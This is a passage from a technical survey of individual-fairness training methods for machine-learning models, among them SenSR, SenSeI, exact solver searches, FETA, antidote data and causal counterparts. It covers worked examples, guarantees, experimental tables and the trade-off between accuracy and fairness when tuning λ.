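3. It updates the charge to max{0, μ − α(ε − average d²)}, where α is a step size. If the altered inputs moved farther than the budget allows, the charge rises. If they moved less, it falls.
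4. It updates the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs, using the original labels.

Step 4 does not use the originals, and the objective has no penalty weight λ. A developer who wants a different balance between accuracy and fairness has to change the budget or the metric.

### A search worked by hand

Suppose a lender's model has two features and computes the logit z = a + b. Feature a mostly indicates the applicant's group, and b measures income. The fair metric ignores a, so the squared distance is the squared change in b. An applicant at a = 1, b = 1 repaid an earlier loan, so the correct label is "will repay". The model gives this label a probability of 88%. The penalty μ is 0.2, and the search uses a step size of 5.

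| | a | b | Logit | Loss | Charge (μd²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original applicant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0 |
| After one step | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| After two steps | −1.14 | 0.05 | −1.08 | 1.37 | 0.18 |

At the start, lowering either feature raises the loss at the same rate, 0.119 per unit. The penalty has no effect yet, because the squared distance is flat at zero. The first step therefore lowers both features by 5 × 0.119 = 0.60. The loss now rises faster, by 0.308 per unit, but lowering b further also adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.238 per unit to the penalty. The net increase is 0.308 per unit for a and only 0.070 for b, so the second step mostly changes a. The model now predicts that this applicant will default, largely because of a, which should not affect the prediction.

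If the search stops here and the budget is 0.1, the squared distance of 0.89 exceeds the budget. With α = 0.1, the charge therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.28, which will restrict changes to b more strongly in the next search. The model then trains on the altered applicant with the label "will repay". At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on a drops from 1 to 0.915 and the weight on b rises to 1.004. Ordinary training on the original applicant would have raised both weights by 0.012.

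The penalty doesn't apply to movement along a, so with more steps a would keep falling and the loss would keep growing. In practice, the number of steps sets the limit. Yurochkin and colleagues' published program first moves each input along the sensitive directions only, then moves it in any direction with the usual penalty. They found that small steps in the first stage could leave the unfairness in place, while large ones did no apparent harm. In the second stage, large steps could prevent the model from learning its task, so they set that stage's step size to a tenth of the budget.

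Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Yurochkin and Sun used 10 steps per batch for toxic comments and 60 for biographies, so training a full language model this way would take many times the usual computation. They avoided most of this extra computation by training only a small network on top of fixed sentence representations.

The search also makes mistakes in the metric more harmful. SenSR assumes that every comparable input should have the original's label. If the metric wrongly treats "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as comparable, random swaps produce this asymmetric pair only occasionally. A search for the highest loss tends to select such pairs, because a model that correctly tells the two sentences apart has a high loss on the altered one.

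### What SenSR guarantees

Yurochkin and colleagues prove that fairness on the training data carries over to new data. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The input space is bounded, with a diameter of at most D.
- The loss lies between 0 and some maximum M, and changes by at most L for each unit of fair distance.
- The squared distance under the estimated metric differs from the true one by at most κD².

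With n training examples, the worst-case loss on the training data then differs from its true value by at most

δₙ = 48C/√n + 48LD²/√(nε) + LκD²/√ε + M√(ln(2/t)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − t, for every model in the class at once. C measures how complex that class is. If the class contains some model whose true worst-case loss is at most δ*, the model that minimises SenSR's training objective has a fairness gap of at most δ* + 2δₙ. A similar result says that the gap on the training data is close to the true gap, so a developer can use it to check a finished model.

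More data shrinks every term except the third, which comes from errors in the metric. If L and D are both 1, κ is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, this term is 0.16 however large the dataset is. The guarantee is also weak when no model is both fair and accurate, because δ* is then large. Finally, the guarantee applies to the best possible solution of the training problem, which gradient descent on a neural network may not find.

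The second assumption fits the experiments poorly, though the paper does not discuss this. Under Yurochkin and colleagues' metric, two inputs that differ only along the sensitive directions are at distance zero. The assumption limits the difference in their losses to at most L times that distance, so it holds only for models that already ignore those directions. Giving the sensitive directions a small positive weight in the metric would fix this but increase L. With a weight of 0.0001 in the squared distance, L can be 100 times the loss's ordinary rate of change, and two terms of the bound grow with L.

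### The sentiment experiment

To test SenSR on words, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell positive words such as "smart" from negative ones such as "anxiety". The network received each word as a list of numbers from GloVe, a standard set of word representations. They then used the network to score people's names, which should have no sentiment, by subtracting the logit for "negative" from the logit for "positive". They compared the average scores of typically white and typically African-American names, and made the same comparison for female and male names and for the two sentences about Italian and Mexican food.

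| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Sensitive directions removed beforehand | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| Worst-case search with ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| SenSR, directions from New York baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from hand-picked names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

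A race gap of 7.01 is enough to move the probability of "positive" from 50% to 99.9%, whereas a gap of 0.30 moves it from 50% to 57%. When SenSR reduced the gap from 7.01 to 0.30, accuracy fell by one percentage point, about the same as the variation between repeated runs.

Worst-case training with ordinary Euclidean distance left more than half of the race gap, so most of SenSR's benefit comes from the fair metric rather than from the search alone. Deleting the sensitive directions before training took less computation than SenSR but removed 86% of the gap, compared with SenSR's 96%. SenSR probably did better because the 50 sensitive directions do not capture every difference between names. Its search can use its budget to move outside those directions, while deletion leaves the remaining differences untouched.

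The hand-picked names were the same ones used in the test, whereas only 32 of the New York names appear there, so the cuisine gap is the better check of how far the fairness extends. Yurochkin and colleagues interpret its rise from 0.23 to 1.11 as overfitting to the chosen names, though it remained well below the 4.10 of ordinary training.

### SenSeI: searching for the largest output gap

SenSeI, short for sensitive set invariance, keeps the search but changes what it maximises. SenSR looks for a high loss, whereas SenSeI looks for a large difference between the model's outputs on the original and on the altered copy. Yurochkin and Sun define the penalty R as the largest average output gap that moves within the budget can produce, and train the model on

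objective = loss + λR

The same duality turns the budget into a charge. For each example x, the program searches for the x′ that maximises

D(h(x), h(x′)) − μ d(x, x′)

where h is the model and D the distance between outputs. It then adjusts μ as SenSR does, and updates the model to reduce the ordinary loss on the original plus λ times the output gap. The search uses no labels.

If D is the mean squared logit difference, both D and its gradient are zero at the original input, so a search that starts there never moves. The search has to start from a slightly shifted copy instead.

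The lending example also shows a risk of SenSeI's penalty. For the altered applicant at a = −1.14, b = 0.05, the logits differ by 3.08. To close this gap, the penalty lowers the weight on a, but it also lowers the weight on b, about 44% as strongly. SenSR's update on the same applicant slightly raised the weight on b. So if the budget lets the search change a relevant feature, SenSeI trains the model to rely less on that feature, and only the ordinary loss counteracts this. A tighter budget reduces the problem.

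SenSeI's fairness notion limits an average, so it does not protect every individual, but it does limit how many people can be treated badly. If the penalty R is 0.01, at most 10% of people can have an output gap of 0.1 or more with somebody within distance ε of them. In general, the share with a gap of at least τ is no more than R/τ.

The generalisation guarantee needs weaker assumptions than SenSR's. The inputs and outputs must have bounded diameters, D_X and D_Y, and the model class must have limited complexity J. No assumption ties the loss to the fair metric, so the problem with free sensitive directions does not arise. With probability at least 1 − t, the penalty measured on n training examples differs from its true value by at most

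48(J + D_X D_Y/ε)/√n + D_Y√(ln(2/t)/(2n))

The constants are large, however. If both diameters are 1 and ε is 0.1, the term containing ε equals 480/√n, which falls below 1, the penalty's maximum, only with more than 230,400 examples. The theorem shows that more data makes the measured penalty reliable, but the bound is too loose to give a useful figure for a dataset the size of the census records.

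On toxic comments, the search did only slightly better than random swaps. Its predictions were somewhat more consistent, but its balanced accuracy was slightly lower. A plausible reason for the small difference is that Yurochkin and Sun built SenSeI's fair metric from the same list of terms that the random method used, so both methods relied on the same information about which differences to ignore.

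### Exact searches

A gradient search can stop at a local peak and miss a worse alteration elsewhere. Benussi and colleagues replace it with mixed-integer linear programming, a technique for finding the best solution to a problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables. They enclose each curved function in the network between straight-line segments, so a solver can search the whole permitted region and calculate how far its answer could be from the true maximum. Their budget applies to each example separately, so none can be moved farther than ε.

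Training uses the ordinary loss for the first half of the run, then adds, with equal weight, the gap between the network's outputs for a person and for the worst-case counterpart the solver finds. The comparison with SenSR used four datasets about income, credit and crime, and measured an upper bound on the output difference between any two people within distance 0.2 of each other. For networks with more than one hidden layer, this bound was on average 27,739 times smaller than with SenSR. Balanced accuracy rose slightly with both methods.

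A factor that large reflects how close the bound came to zero more than how much harm the training prevented. Probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a ratio of 27,739 means that the bound was below 0.00004 for at least some networks. For most decisions, a difference of 0.001 would be just as good. The test also uses the same metric and distance as the training. Training took about three hours on average for networks with at most two hidden layers of 64 units, so the method is impractical for large models.

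*FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) also uses an exact solver, but with a simpler notion of fairness, under which two people who differ only in sensitive attributes must receive the same decision. For each training example, the solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a copy with other sensitive attributes on which the decision flips. If there are several, it picks the one with the largest change in probability. The method adds this copy to the batch with the original's label and trains on both. The weights on the two losses are positive, so the objective never rewards a worse answer on either version.

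The solver is slow, so Mohammadi and colleagues start from a trained network and search for counterexamples on a sample of the data (1% for the largest dataset). The next table shows the share of test examples with a counterexample before and after 50 passes of retraining.

| Dataset | Counterexamples before | Counterexamples after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 29.8% | 17.7% | 76.7% | 75.7% |
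| Census income | 89.4% | 15.3% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Law school | 41.2% | 7.6% | 82.7% | 85.0% |

Retraining removed most counterexamples on the two larger datasets, but many remained. To remove them all, Mohammadi and colleagues add a vote at prediction time. The program considers every combination of sensitive attributes for the person and returns the majority decision, so changing those attributes cannot change the result. The vote lowered the original network's accuracy on the census data from 81.6% to 73.2%. Accuracy was 79.5% when the vote was used with the retrained network, and prediction took 10 seconds instead of 120 because fewer decisions needed correcting.

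A developer could satisfy this notion of fairness with far less work by deleting the sensitive columns. Mohammadi and colleagues report that deletion gives lower accuracy on the three datasets (70.3%, 78.9% and 74.2%) than retraining plus the vote (75.3%, 79.5% and 84.1%). But they trained the model without sensitive columns for the same number of passes and on the same share of the data as the retraining, and the retrained network had already learned from the full dataset. The comparison may therefore understate the accuracy of deletion. None of these methods accounts for other columns that correlate with race or gender, though a fair metric can.

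### Keeping the counterparts realistic

A search that freely changes sensitive features can produce records of people who could not exist. In *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness*, Li, Xia and Liu (2023) give the example of a search that changes age and produces a five-year-old with a doctorate. Because the search treats categories as continuous numbers, it can also create someone with half a bachelor's degree and half a doctorate. Li and colleagues argue that training on such records reduces accuracy for the sake of cases that never occur.

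An alternative is to generate realistic counterparts before training. In this method, two records are comparable if they have the same label, differ in at most a set number of categorical features, and differ by at most a set amount in each continuous feature. The sensitive attributes can differ freely. A generator network takes a record and a new set of sensitive attributes, and produces a counterpart with those attributes. A second network learns to distinguish generated pairs from real comparable pairs, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. A filter then discards any generated record that is not comparable to its original.

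A developer can add the resulting "antidote data" to the training set, which works with any kind of model. The other option, AntiDRO, trains on each example together with whichever of its generated counterparts currently has the highest loss. This still trains against the worst case but chooses from a fixed set of plausible records, so it needs no gradient search.

On the census data, an ordinarily trained neural network gave comparable high earners scores that differed by 33.2 points out of 100 on average. Adding antidote data reduced this to 26.1, and AntiDRO reduced it to 17.5. SenSR, SenSeI and a third method, LCIFR, left gaps between 27.9 and 32.5. AntiDRO also ranked people more accurately than those three methods, with an AUC of 87.9% against their 86.0% to 87.4%, though ordinary training reached 88.2%.

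These results favour realistic counterparts, but the test measures fairness with the same definition of comparable records that shaped the antidote data, while SenSR and SenSeI trained with a different metric. Li and colleagues offer more direct evidence by training classifiers on altered records alone. A classifier trained on antidote data reached 78.5% accuracy on real people, close to the 84.6% from the original data, while one trained on SenSeI's altered records reached 53.8%. Part of that difference is expected because SenSeI deliberately picks records on which the model's output changes most. Realism also did not account for the whole benefit of adding data, since random comparable records narrowed the gap to 27.9 points, although this took about eleven times as many records.

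*Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) obtains realistic counterparts from a causal model instead. In the earlier example of a defendant whose arrests follow 1 + 2g + u, changing group membership g from 1 to 0 turns five arrests into three. The paper calls such a counterpart a twin. Its fair metric puts a person and all their twins at distance zero, and measures other differences by the parts the causal model leaves unexplained, such as u. A budget of 0.5 therefore permits altered versions of this defendant with 4.5 to 5.5 arrests when g is 1, and 2.5 to 3.5 when g is 0.

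They tried two training methods. The first directly minimises the highest loss over all permitted alterations. The second, CAPIFY, adds three penalties to the ordinary loss: the highest loss among the twins, how steeply the loss changes near the example, and how far the loss departs from a straight line there. The last two penalise instability under small changes, so the method does not have to search around every twin.

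They measure the share of people for whom some permitted alteration reverses the decision. At a budget of 0.05, CAPIFY reduced this share from 21% to 7% on census data and from 21% to 6% on COMPAS, with slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training. The direct method gave 23% and 14%, so it did no better than ordinary training on the census data. Evidently, a worst-case objective is not enough if the optimisation goes badly. Ehyaei and colleagues point out that CAPIFY does not guarantee that the trained model is fair. It also needs a known causal graph.

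### Work since 2025

Some recent research keeps the search for worst-case counterparts but improves the distance it uses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) combines an average budget like SenSR's with the causal twins, so the penalty for moving an example depends on a causal model.

Other methods avoid searching for worst-case counterparts. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from a provably fair network and tries to keep it fair during training. The program randomly misreports the sensitive feature, with a probability chosen to balance the updates for different groups. The paper proves that each update preserves fairness on average over this randomness. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) links similar people in a graph and penalises differences between neighbours' predictions. On COMPAS, this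 penalty kept predictions more stable under changes of race and gender than an older graph penalty did, across a wide range of λ. On census data, the older penalty sometimes improved stability more, but the new one reached similar stability with better predictions.

Researchers now also use the search to test models trained in other ways. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) covers organisations that hold different columns of the same people's records and cannot pool them. It tests its models with a 20-step gradient search along the sensitive features, at four budgets from 0.02 to 0.20.

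### Available software

The easiest starting point is inFairness, a free IBM library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch. It includes programs for training and auditing with SenSR and SenSeI. It can also estimate a fair metric from groups of comparable inputs or from pairs marked as comparable or not, and it can adjust a trained model's outputs without retraining the model. The command "pip install inFairness" installs it.

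Yurochkin and colleagues also published their original SenSR code, and Yurochkin and Sun released theirs with the SenSeI paper. Benussi and colleagues provide public code, as do Li and colleagues, and Mohammadi and colleagues state that theirs is public too. Ehyaei and colleagues do not link to code in their paper, so a developer who wants to use CAPIFY may have to write it from the published formulas.

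## What the penalty costs in clean accuracy

Training on pairs can make a model less accurate on unaltered data. In three experiments by Yurochkin and Sun, accuracy fell by zero to about six percentage points. Depending on the cause, a developer may need a smaller λ or more data, or may find that biased labels make the drop look larger than it is.

### Toxic comments, biographies and incomes

Yurochkin and Sun trained each classifier ten times on different random splits of the data. They measured clean accuracy as balanced accuracy, because most comments are harmless and some occupations are rare. They also measured prediction consistency, the share of test examples whose predicted class stays the same across all their counterparts. A comment that mentions a group has 49 counterparts, one for each of the other terms on a list of 50. Each training run used only 25 of the 50 terms. A biography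 has one counterpart, with the name and the gendered words swapped.

| Training | Comments: balanced accuracy | Comments: consistency | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 62.1% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Logit pairing | 79.5% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 97.7% |

On comments, the three methods lost 1.2 to 1.6 points of balanced accuracy and gained 11 to 15 points of consistency. The loss is small but probably real, since balanced accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.6 points between runs. Each method's consistency varied by four to five points between runs, so the ranking of the three methods on consistency is less certain. Even with SenSeI, 22.7% of the comments were classified differently for at least one of the 50 terms.

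On biographies, consistency improved with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. Consistency is also easier to reach for biographies than for comments, because a biography has to pass only one comparison, while a comment has to pass 49.

The third task is to predict income from the census records. Spouse consistency is the share of people who get the same prediction as a husband and as a wife, and race-gender consistency is the share who get the same prediction in all four combinations of race and gender. The last two columns of the next table show group fairness, one for gender and one for race. For each income class, Yurochkin and Sun compared how often the model correctly classifies the men and the women in that class, and they did the same for the two racial categories. Each column gives the larger of the differences for the two income classes, in percentage points.

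| Training | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Race-gender consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 21.6 | 10.5 |
| Sensitive directions removed beforehand | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| CoCL | 79.0% | not reported | not reported | 20.1 | 10.9 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 8.7 | 6.7 |
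| SenSeI (λ = 40) | 76.8% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Adversarial debiasing and CoCL aim for group fairness. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess the protected attribute from the classifier's output, and trains the classifier to prevent this. It halved the gender gap, but its individual predictions were less consistent than those from ordinary training.

SenSR lowered balanced accuracy by 4.0 points while raising spouse consistency by 8.6 points and race-gender consistency by 11.9. SenSeI lowered balanced accuracy by another 2.1 points with little gain in individual fairness, since spouse consistency rose by 1.1 points and race-gender consistency fell by 2.1. Its main advantage over SenSR was a smaller gender gap. A developer who cares mostly about consistent treatment of individuals would have little reason to accept the further loss of accuracy.

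### When the altered feature predicts the label

If the feature that the model has to ignore carries information about the label, equal treatment lowers accuracy however the model is trained. Suppose two groups are the same size, 60% of the first and 40% of the second have positive labels, and the model's only input is group membership. The best classifier predicts "positive" for the first group and "negative" for the second, and is right 60% of the time. A classifier that gives both groups the same answer is right for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, or 50% overall, which is ten points lower.

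Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove a general version of this result. The best predictor that treats a person and their counterpart equally takes the best unrestricted prediction for each and averages the two, weighted by group size. In the example, it gives everyone a 50% chance of a positive label. The resulting increase in cross-entropy loss is

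extra loss = I(A; Y | U)

where A is the group, Y the label and U everything else about the person. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the group reveals about the label to someone who already knows U. The proof assumes that U is independent of the group, and that the recorded features and the group together determine U exactly.

The formula explains why the loss in accuracy can differ between biographies and comments. Men and women have different occupations on average, but a biography usually describes the person's work, so the pronoun adds little information. A short comment may contain few clues besides the group term.

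Accuracy can exaggerate or hide how much the penalty worsens predictions. In the 60/40 example, accuracy drops by ten points, but the loss rises only from 0.673 to 0.693. If the rates are 90% and 70% instead, the best classifier already predicts "positive" for everyone, so equal treatment doesn't reduce accuracy. The loss still rises from 0.468 to 0.500 because the model's probabilities become less precise. A developer whose system uses the scores themselves, for instance to set prices, should therefore track the loss as well as the accuracy.

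Zhou and colleagues also turn their result into a method that needs no retraining. It runs an existing model on the person and on the counterpart, and returns the weighted average of the two predictions. If the counterparts are correct, both receive exactly the same output, though each decision takes two predictions.

For models that predict a number, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that the risk of the best fair predictor exceeds that of the best unrestricted predictor by at most the unrestricted predictor's unfairness. In theory, a model whose predictions hardly depend on the sensitive attribute would therefore lose little accuracy if made fair.

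### When the recorded labels are biased

The ten-point drop in the example is a real loss only if the labels are right. Suppose that half of each group truly deserves a positive label, but whoever recorded the labels favoured the first group, marking a fifth of its negatives as positive and a fifth of the second group's positives as negative. The recorded positive rates are then 60% and 40%, as before. The classifier that separates the groups scores 60% against these records but only 50% against the true labels. The equal classifier scores 50% against both, so treating the groups equally does not reduce accuracy against the true labels.

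Yurochkin and Sun show the same effect in a two-dimensional simulation. Points at the same height are similar by definition, but the labels in the training data also depend on horizontal position. At small λ the classifier reproduces this bias. As λ grows, its decision boundary rotates until it is horizontal, and its predictions no longer depend on horizontal position. This correction would lower accuracy measured on the biased labels.

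*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) gives conditions under which the fair predictor is also the most accurate one on unbiased data. They cover data in which biased selection of people created the link between group and label. The result holds if selection depended on people's features. If it depended on their labels, each label must also be as common in the biased data as in the unbiased data. The paper finds no comparably simple conditions for wrongly recorded labels, as in the example above.

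A developer cannot tell which case applies from the training data alone, because biased and unbiased labeling can produce identical records. The developer needs outside evidence, such as a sample of cases that several people have relabeled without seeing group membership. If clean accuracy falls when measured against the original labels but not against the new ones, the original labels probably caused the apparent loss.

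### Useful features and limited data

The first explanation does not fit the income results well. The classifier without access to the sensitive directions reached 82.7% accuracy, only 0.2 points below ordinary training. Ignoring those directions therefore explains little of the four to six points that SenSR and SenSeI lost. A likely cause of the rest is that the searches also change features that matter for income.

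Researchers who protect image classifiers against attackers have studied this kind of accuracy loss for years. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that clean accuracy and robustness conflict even in a simple setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, explains the result by noting that on some data a classifier can reach high accuracy only by using many weakly informative features, which every robust classifier has to ignore.

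In an invented example, the label is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 independent features equals 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the sum of all the features averages 300 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label moves that average to 300 in the wrong direction, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. If the only other feature is right 90% of the time and is too large for such a shift to flip its sign, a robust classifier has to rely on it and is only about 90% accurate.

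More data would not help in this example, because the weak features are both useful and easy to alter. A fair metric can create the same situation if it allows small changes to many features that each weakly predict income. A worst-case search can then combine those changes, and training removes the information the features carry together.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two goals with an identity:

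robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of examples that the model gets right but could get wrong after a permitted alteration. If a model misclassifies 10% of the clean examples and gets another 15% right but too close to the decision boundary, its robust error is the sum, 25%. The training method TRADES has the same form as a pairing penalty. One term lowers the clean error, a second pushes the boundary away from the data, and a weight sets the balance between them.

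### When every counterpart has the right label

Limited data can raise the clean error even if every altered copy is labelled correctly and the ideal model would be both accurate and fair. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes part of the tradeoff to limited data.

This example is not from the paper. The true value is y = a − c, and a third feature, b, has no effect. The training data contain a single example with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so y = 1. Linear regression that starts with all weights at zero finds the smallest weights that fit, which are 1 for a and 0 for b and c. The only error is in the weight for c, which should be −1. If the features are independent with mean zero, and c has a variance of 1, the average squared error on new data is 1.

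Now the developer adds a counterpart with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1. Its true value is also 1, so the model should treat the two equally. The smallest weights that fit both examples are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The model now treats the pair equally but puts weight on b, which is irrelevant. If b has a variance of 10, the average squared error rises to 0.5² × 10 + 0.5² × 1 = 2.75.

Unlabelled data can fix this. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels many extra examples, and the robust model then trains on them together with the original data. In this example, the extra data show that b varies widely, so putting weight on it would change many predictions. Among the weights that fit the pair, 1, −0.09 and −0.91 give the predictions closest to the ordinary model's. The error falls to 0.09, compared with 1 for ordinary training. The 2020 paper proves that robust self-training removes the conflict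 in linear regression without noise, and tests the method on small images altered in several ways.

A developer of a toxicity classifier usually has plenty of unlabelled comments and could try the same thing. It is safer to use an ordinary model to label only comments that mention no group, because it would label "Some people are gay" as toxic.

Making image models resistant to attacks still tends to reduce their clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 attack-resistant models with ordinary ones. Where he knew the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the resistant models were 4.0 to 14.0 points less accurate on average, depending on the images and the attack. Only two models beat their ordinary equivalents, each by 0.4 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the trade-off hard to handle and lists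 unlabelled data among the main ways to reduce it.

These figures probably overstate how much paired training lowers clean accuracy, because an image attacker can alter every pixel, while a name swap changes a few words. Bunzel's results also suggest that clean accuracy falls less when a model is trained to resist narrower alterations. On one set of small pictures, it fell by 7.9 points with training against the stronger of two attacks and by 4.0 with training against the weaker one. A developer who loses too much accuracy with a worst-case search should therefore check whether the search allows larger alterations than the fairness requirement needs.

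Bunzel also criticises studies of robust models for usually omitting the clean accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture, an omission that fairness papers should avoid. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell whether a robust model's clean accuracy of 84% is a drop of two points or ten.

### When the penalty helps

A penalty can also improve accuracy by removing a misleading cue. Yurochkin and Sun offer this explanation for the biographies, where gender is correlated with occupation but does not determine it. Their evidence is weak, since SenSeI's gain of 0.1 points is smaller than the 0.3-point variation between runs. They have stronger evidence that consistency kept rising with λ without a fall in accuracy.

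Clearer gains appear in small datasets, where a penalty can stop the model from fitting noise. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* reports results on two such datasets, with five random splits each. One records the time until the next arrest for 432 released prisoners, and the other records the time until death for 481 patients. The C-index measures accuracy as the chance that the model ranks two people's risks in the right order. With a strong fairness penalty, it rose from 0.56 to 0.64 for the prisoners but fell from 0.67 to 0.54 for the patients. The datasets are about the same size and the penalty is the same, so a developer cannot predict from dataset size whether the penalty will help.

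### Comparing people with their neighbourhood

That paper mainly proposes a less demanding penalty, which applies to similar people in the data rather than to altered copies. It argues against requiring similar predictions for every pair of similar people, because a few difficult pairs can force large changes to the model and reduce its accuracy for everyone. A violation also does not show which person in the pair received the odd prediction.

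The alternative compares each person's prediction with a weighted average over their neighbours:

rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the prediction for person i, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight of neighbour j. Closer neighbours have larger weights, people beyond a set distance have zero weight, and the weights of each person's neighbours add up to 1. The penalty is λ times the average of rᵢ² over everyone.

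Suppose a person has a prediction of 0.5 and three equally weighted neighbours have 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The neighbourhood average is 0.67, so the person's deviation from it is 0.17 and the square of that is 0.03. The average squared difference over the three pairs is 0.08, so the one unusual neighbour raises a pairwise penalty more than a penalty based on the neighbourhood average.

The relaxed penalty can miss differences between a person and their neighbours. If a person's prediction is 0.5 and their two neighbours' predictions are 0 and 1, the deviation from the average is zero, although the person differs from each neighbour by 0.5. The paper proves that small differences between all neighbouring pairs guarantee small deviations from the average, but the reverse does not hold. When a person has only one neighbour, differences cannot cancel out and the two penalties differ only by a constant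 factor, so the relaxation makes no difference to training on simple pairs.

The paper compared the methods on the census data at similar levels of fairness. The violation rate in the next table is the share of people whose prediction differs from their neighbourhood average by more than 0.005. One version of the new penalty averages the neighbours' probabilities, and the other averages their logits.

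| Method | Balanced accuracy | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.65% | 50.0% |
| SenSeI | 71.00% | 19.4% |
| Pairwise penalty on neighbours | 73.45% | 18.0% |
| Neighbourhood average of probabilities | 73.67% | 18.1% |
| Neighbourhood average of logits | 73.52% | 17.7% |

Both versions beat SenSeI by more than two points, but SenSeI ran with default settings and trains for a different kind of fairness. The pairwise penalty on the same neighbours is a better comparison, and both versions beat it by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The experiment used one random split, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

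The neighbourhood penalty's advantage is larger when the model predicts salaries. With λ at 0.3, it lowered the typical error from 5,252 to 5,097 and reduced the average difference between neighbours' predictions by 11%. The pairwise penalty reduced that difference by 60% but doubled the error to 10,749, even at λ = 0.1, the smallest positive value tried. Because the pairwise penalty is on a larger scale, the experiment may have missed its milder settings. A rescaled pairwise penalty with the same λ had an error of 5,546 and reduced the difference by 5%, which is worse than the neighbourhood penalty on both measures.

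The evidence supports the neighbourhood penalty as an option when pairwise training lowers accuracy too much, but it does not show that pairwise requirements are generally too strict.

In two further experiments on the salary data, stricter definitions of fairness increased the error. When the share of all pairs that counted as neighbours grew from 5% to 25%, the error rose from 5,371 to 6,674. In the second experiment, the penalty focused on the largest deviations instead of the average deviation. The share of people with a deviation above 0.05 fell from 7.6% to 1.3%, but the average absolute error rose from 8,237 to 10,945.

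### Choosing λ

No value of λ suits every task, so a developer has to try a range of values and choose from the results.

The choice starts with setting a minimum accuracy before seeing any results, because afterward it may be tempting to accept whatever accuracy the preferred model has. It helps to express this minimum as a number of mistakes. If a site receives 10,000 comments a day, of which 1,000 are toxic, each percentage point of accuracy lost on toxic comments means ten more missed comments a day, and each point lost on harmless comments means 90 more wrongly flagged. The minimum should be relative to an ordinary model with the same architecture and data, for example "at most one point below ordinary training".

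How much fairness to demand depends on the use. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) suggests that a regulator might set a stricter standard for insurance prices than for efforts to keep customers, and that an insurer could meet each standard with a different value of λ. In its experiments, small values of λ had little effect on fairness.

The next step is to train models with λ = 0 and with values that roughly triple each time, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, until accuracy falls below the floor. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) points out that at very large values the model can give everyone the same output. Each value needs several runs with different random seeds, since a single run can make a bad setting look good.

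The developer then plots accuracy against consistency, with one point for each model. The next table shows part of such a sweep from *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, for the version that averages probabilities. Agreement is the average share of a person's five nearest neighbours who receive the same predicted class as that person.

| λ | Census: AUC | Census: agreement | COMPAS: AUC | COMPAS: agreement |
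|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.7% | 89.3% | 67.4% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 87.9% | 90.5% | 67.8% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 91.2% | 67.3% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 87.4% | 91.1% | 66.1% | 93.9% |
| 30 | 87.2% | 91.8% | 63.6% | 95.9% |
| 100 | 87.0% | 92.5% | 62.3% | 98.7% |
| 500 | 87.4% | 94.7% | 61.8% | 99.0% |

Some settings are never worth choosing because another setting is both more accurate and fairer. On both datasets, λ = 1 beats ordinary training on accuracy and fairness. On the census data, λ = 500 likewise beats λ = 30 and λ = 100. Raising λ therefore does not steadily trade accuracy for fairness, and a developer who stops at the first drop in accuracy may miss the best setting.

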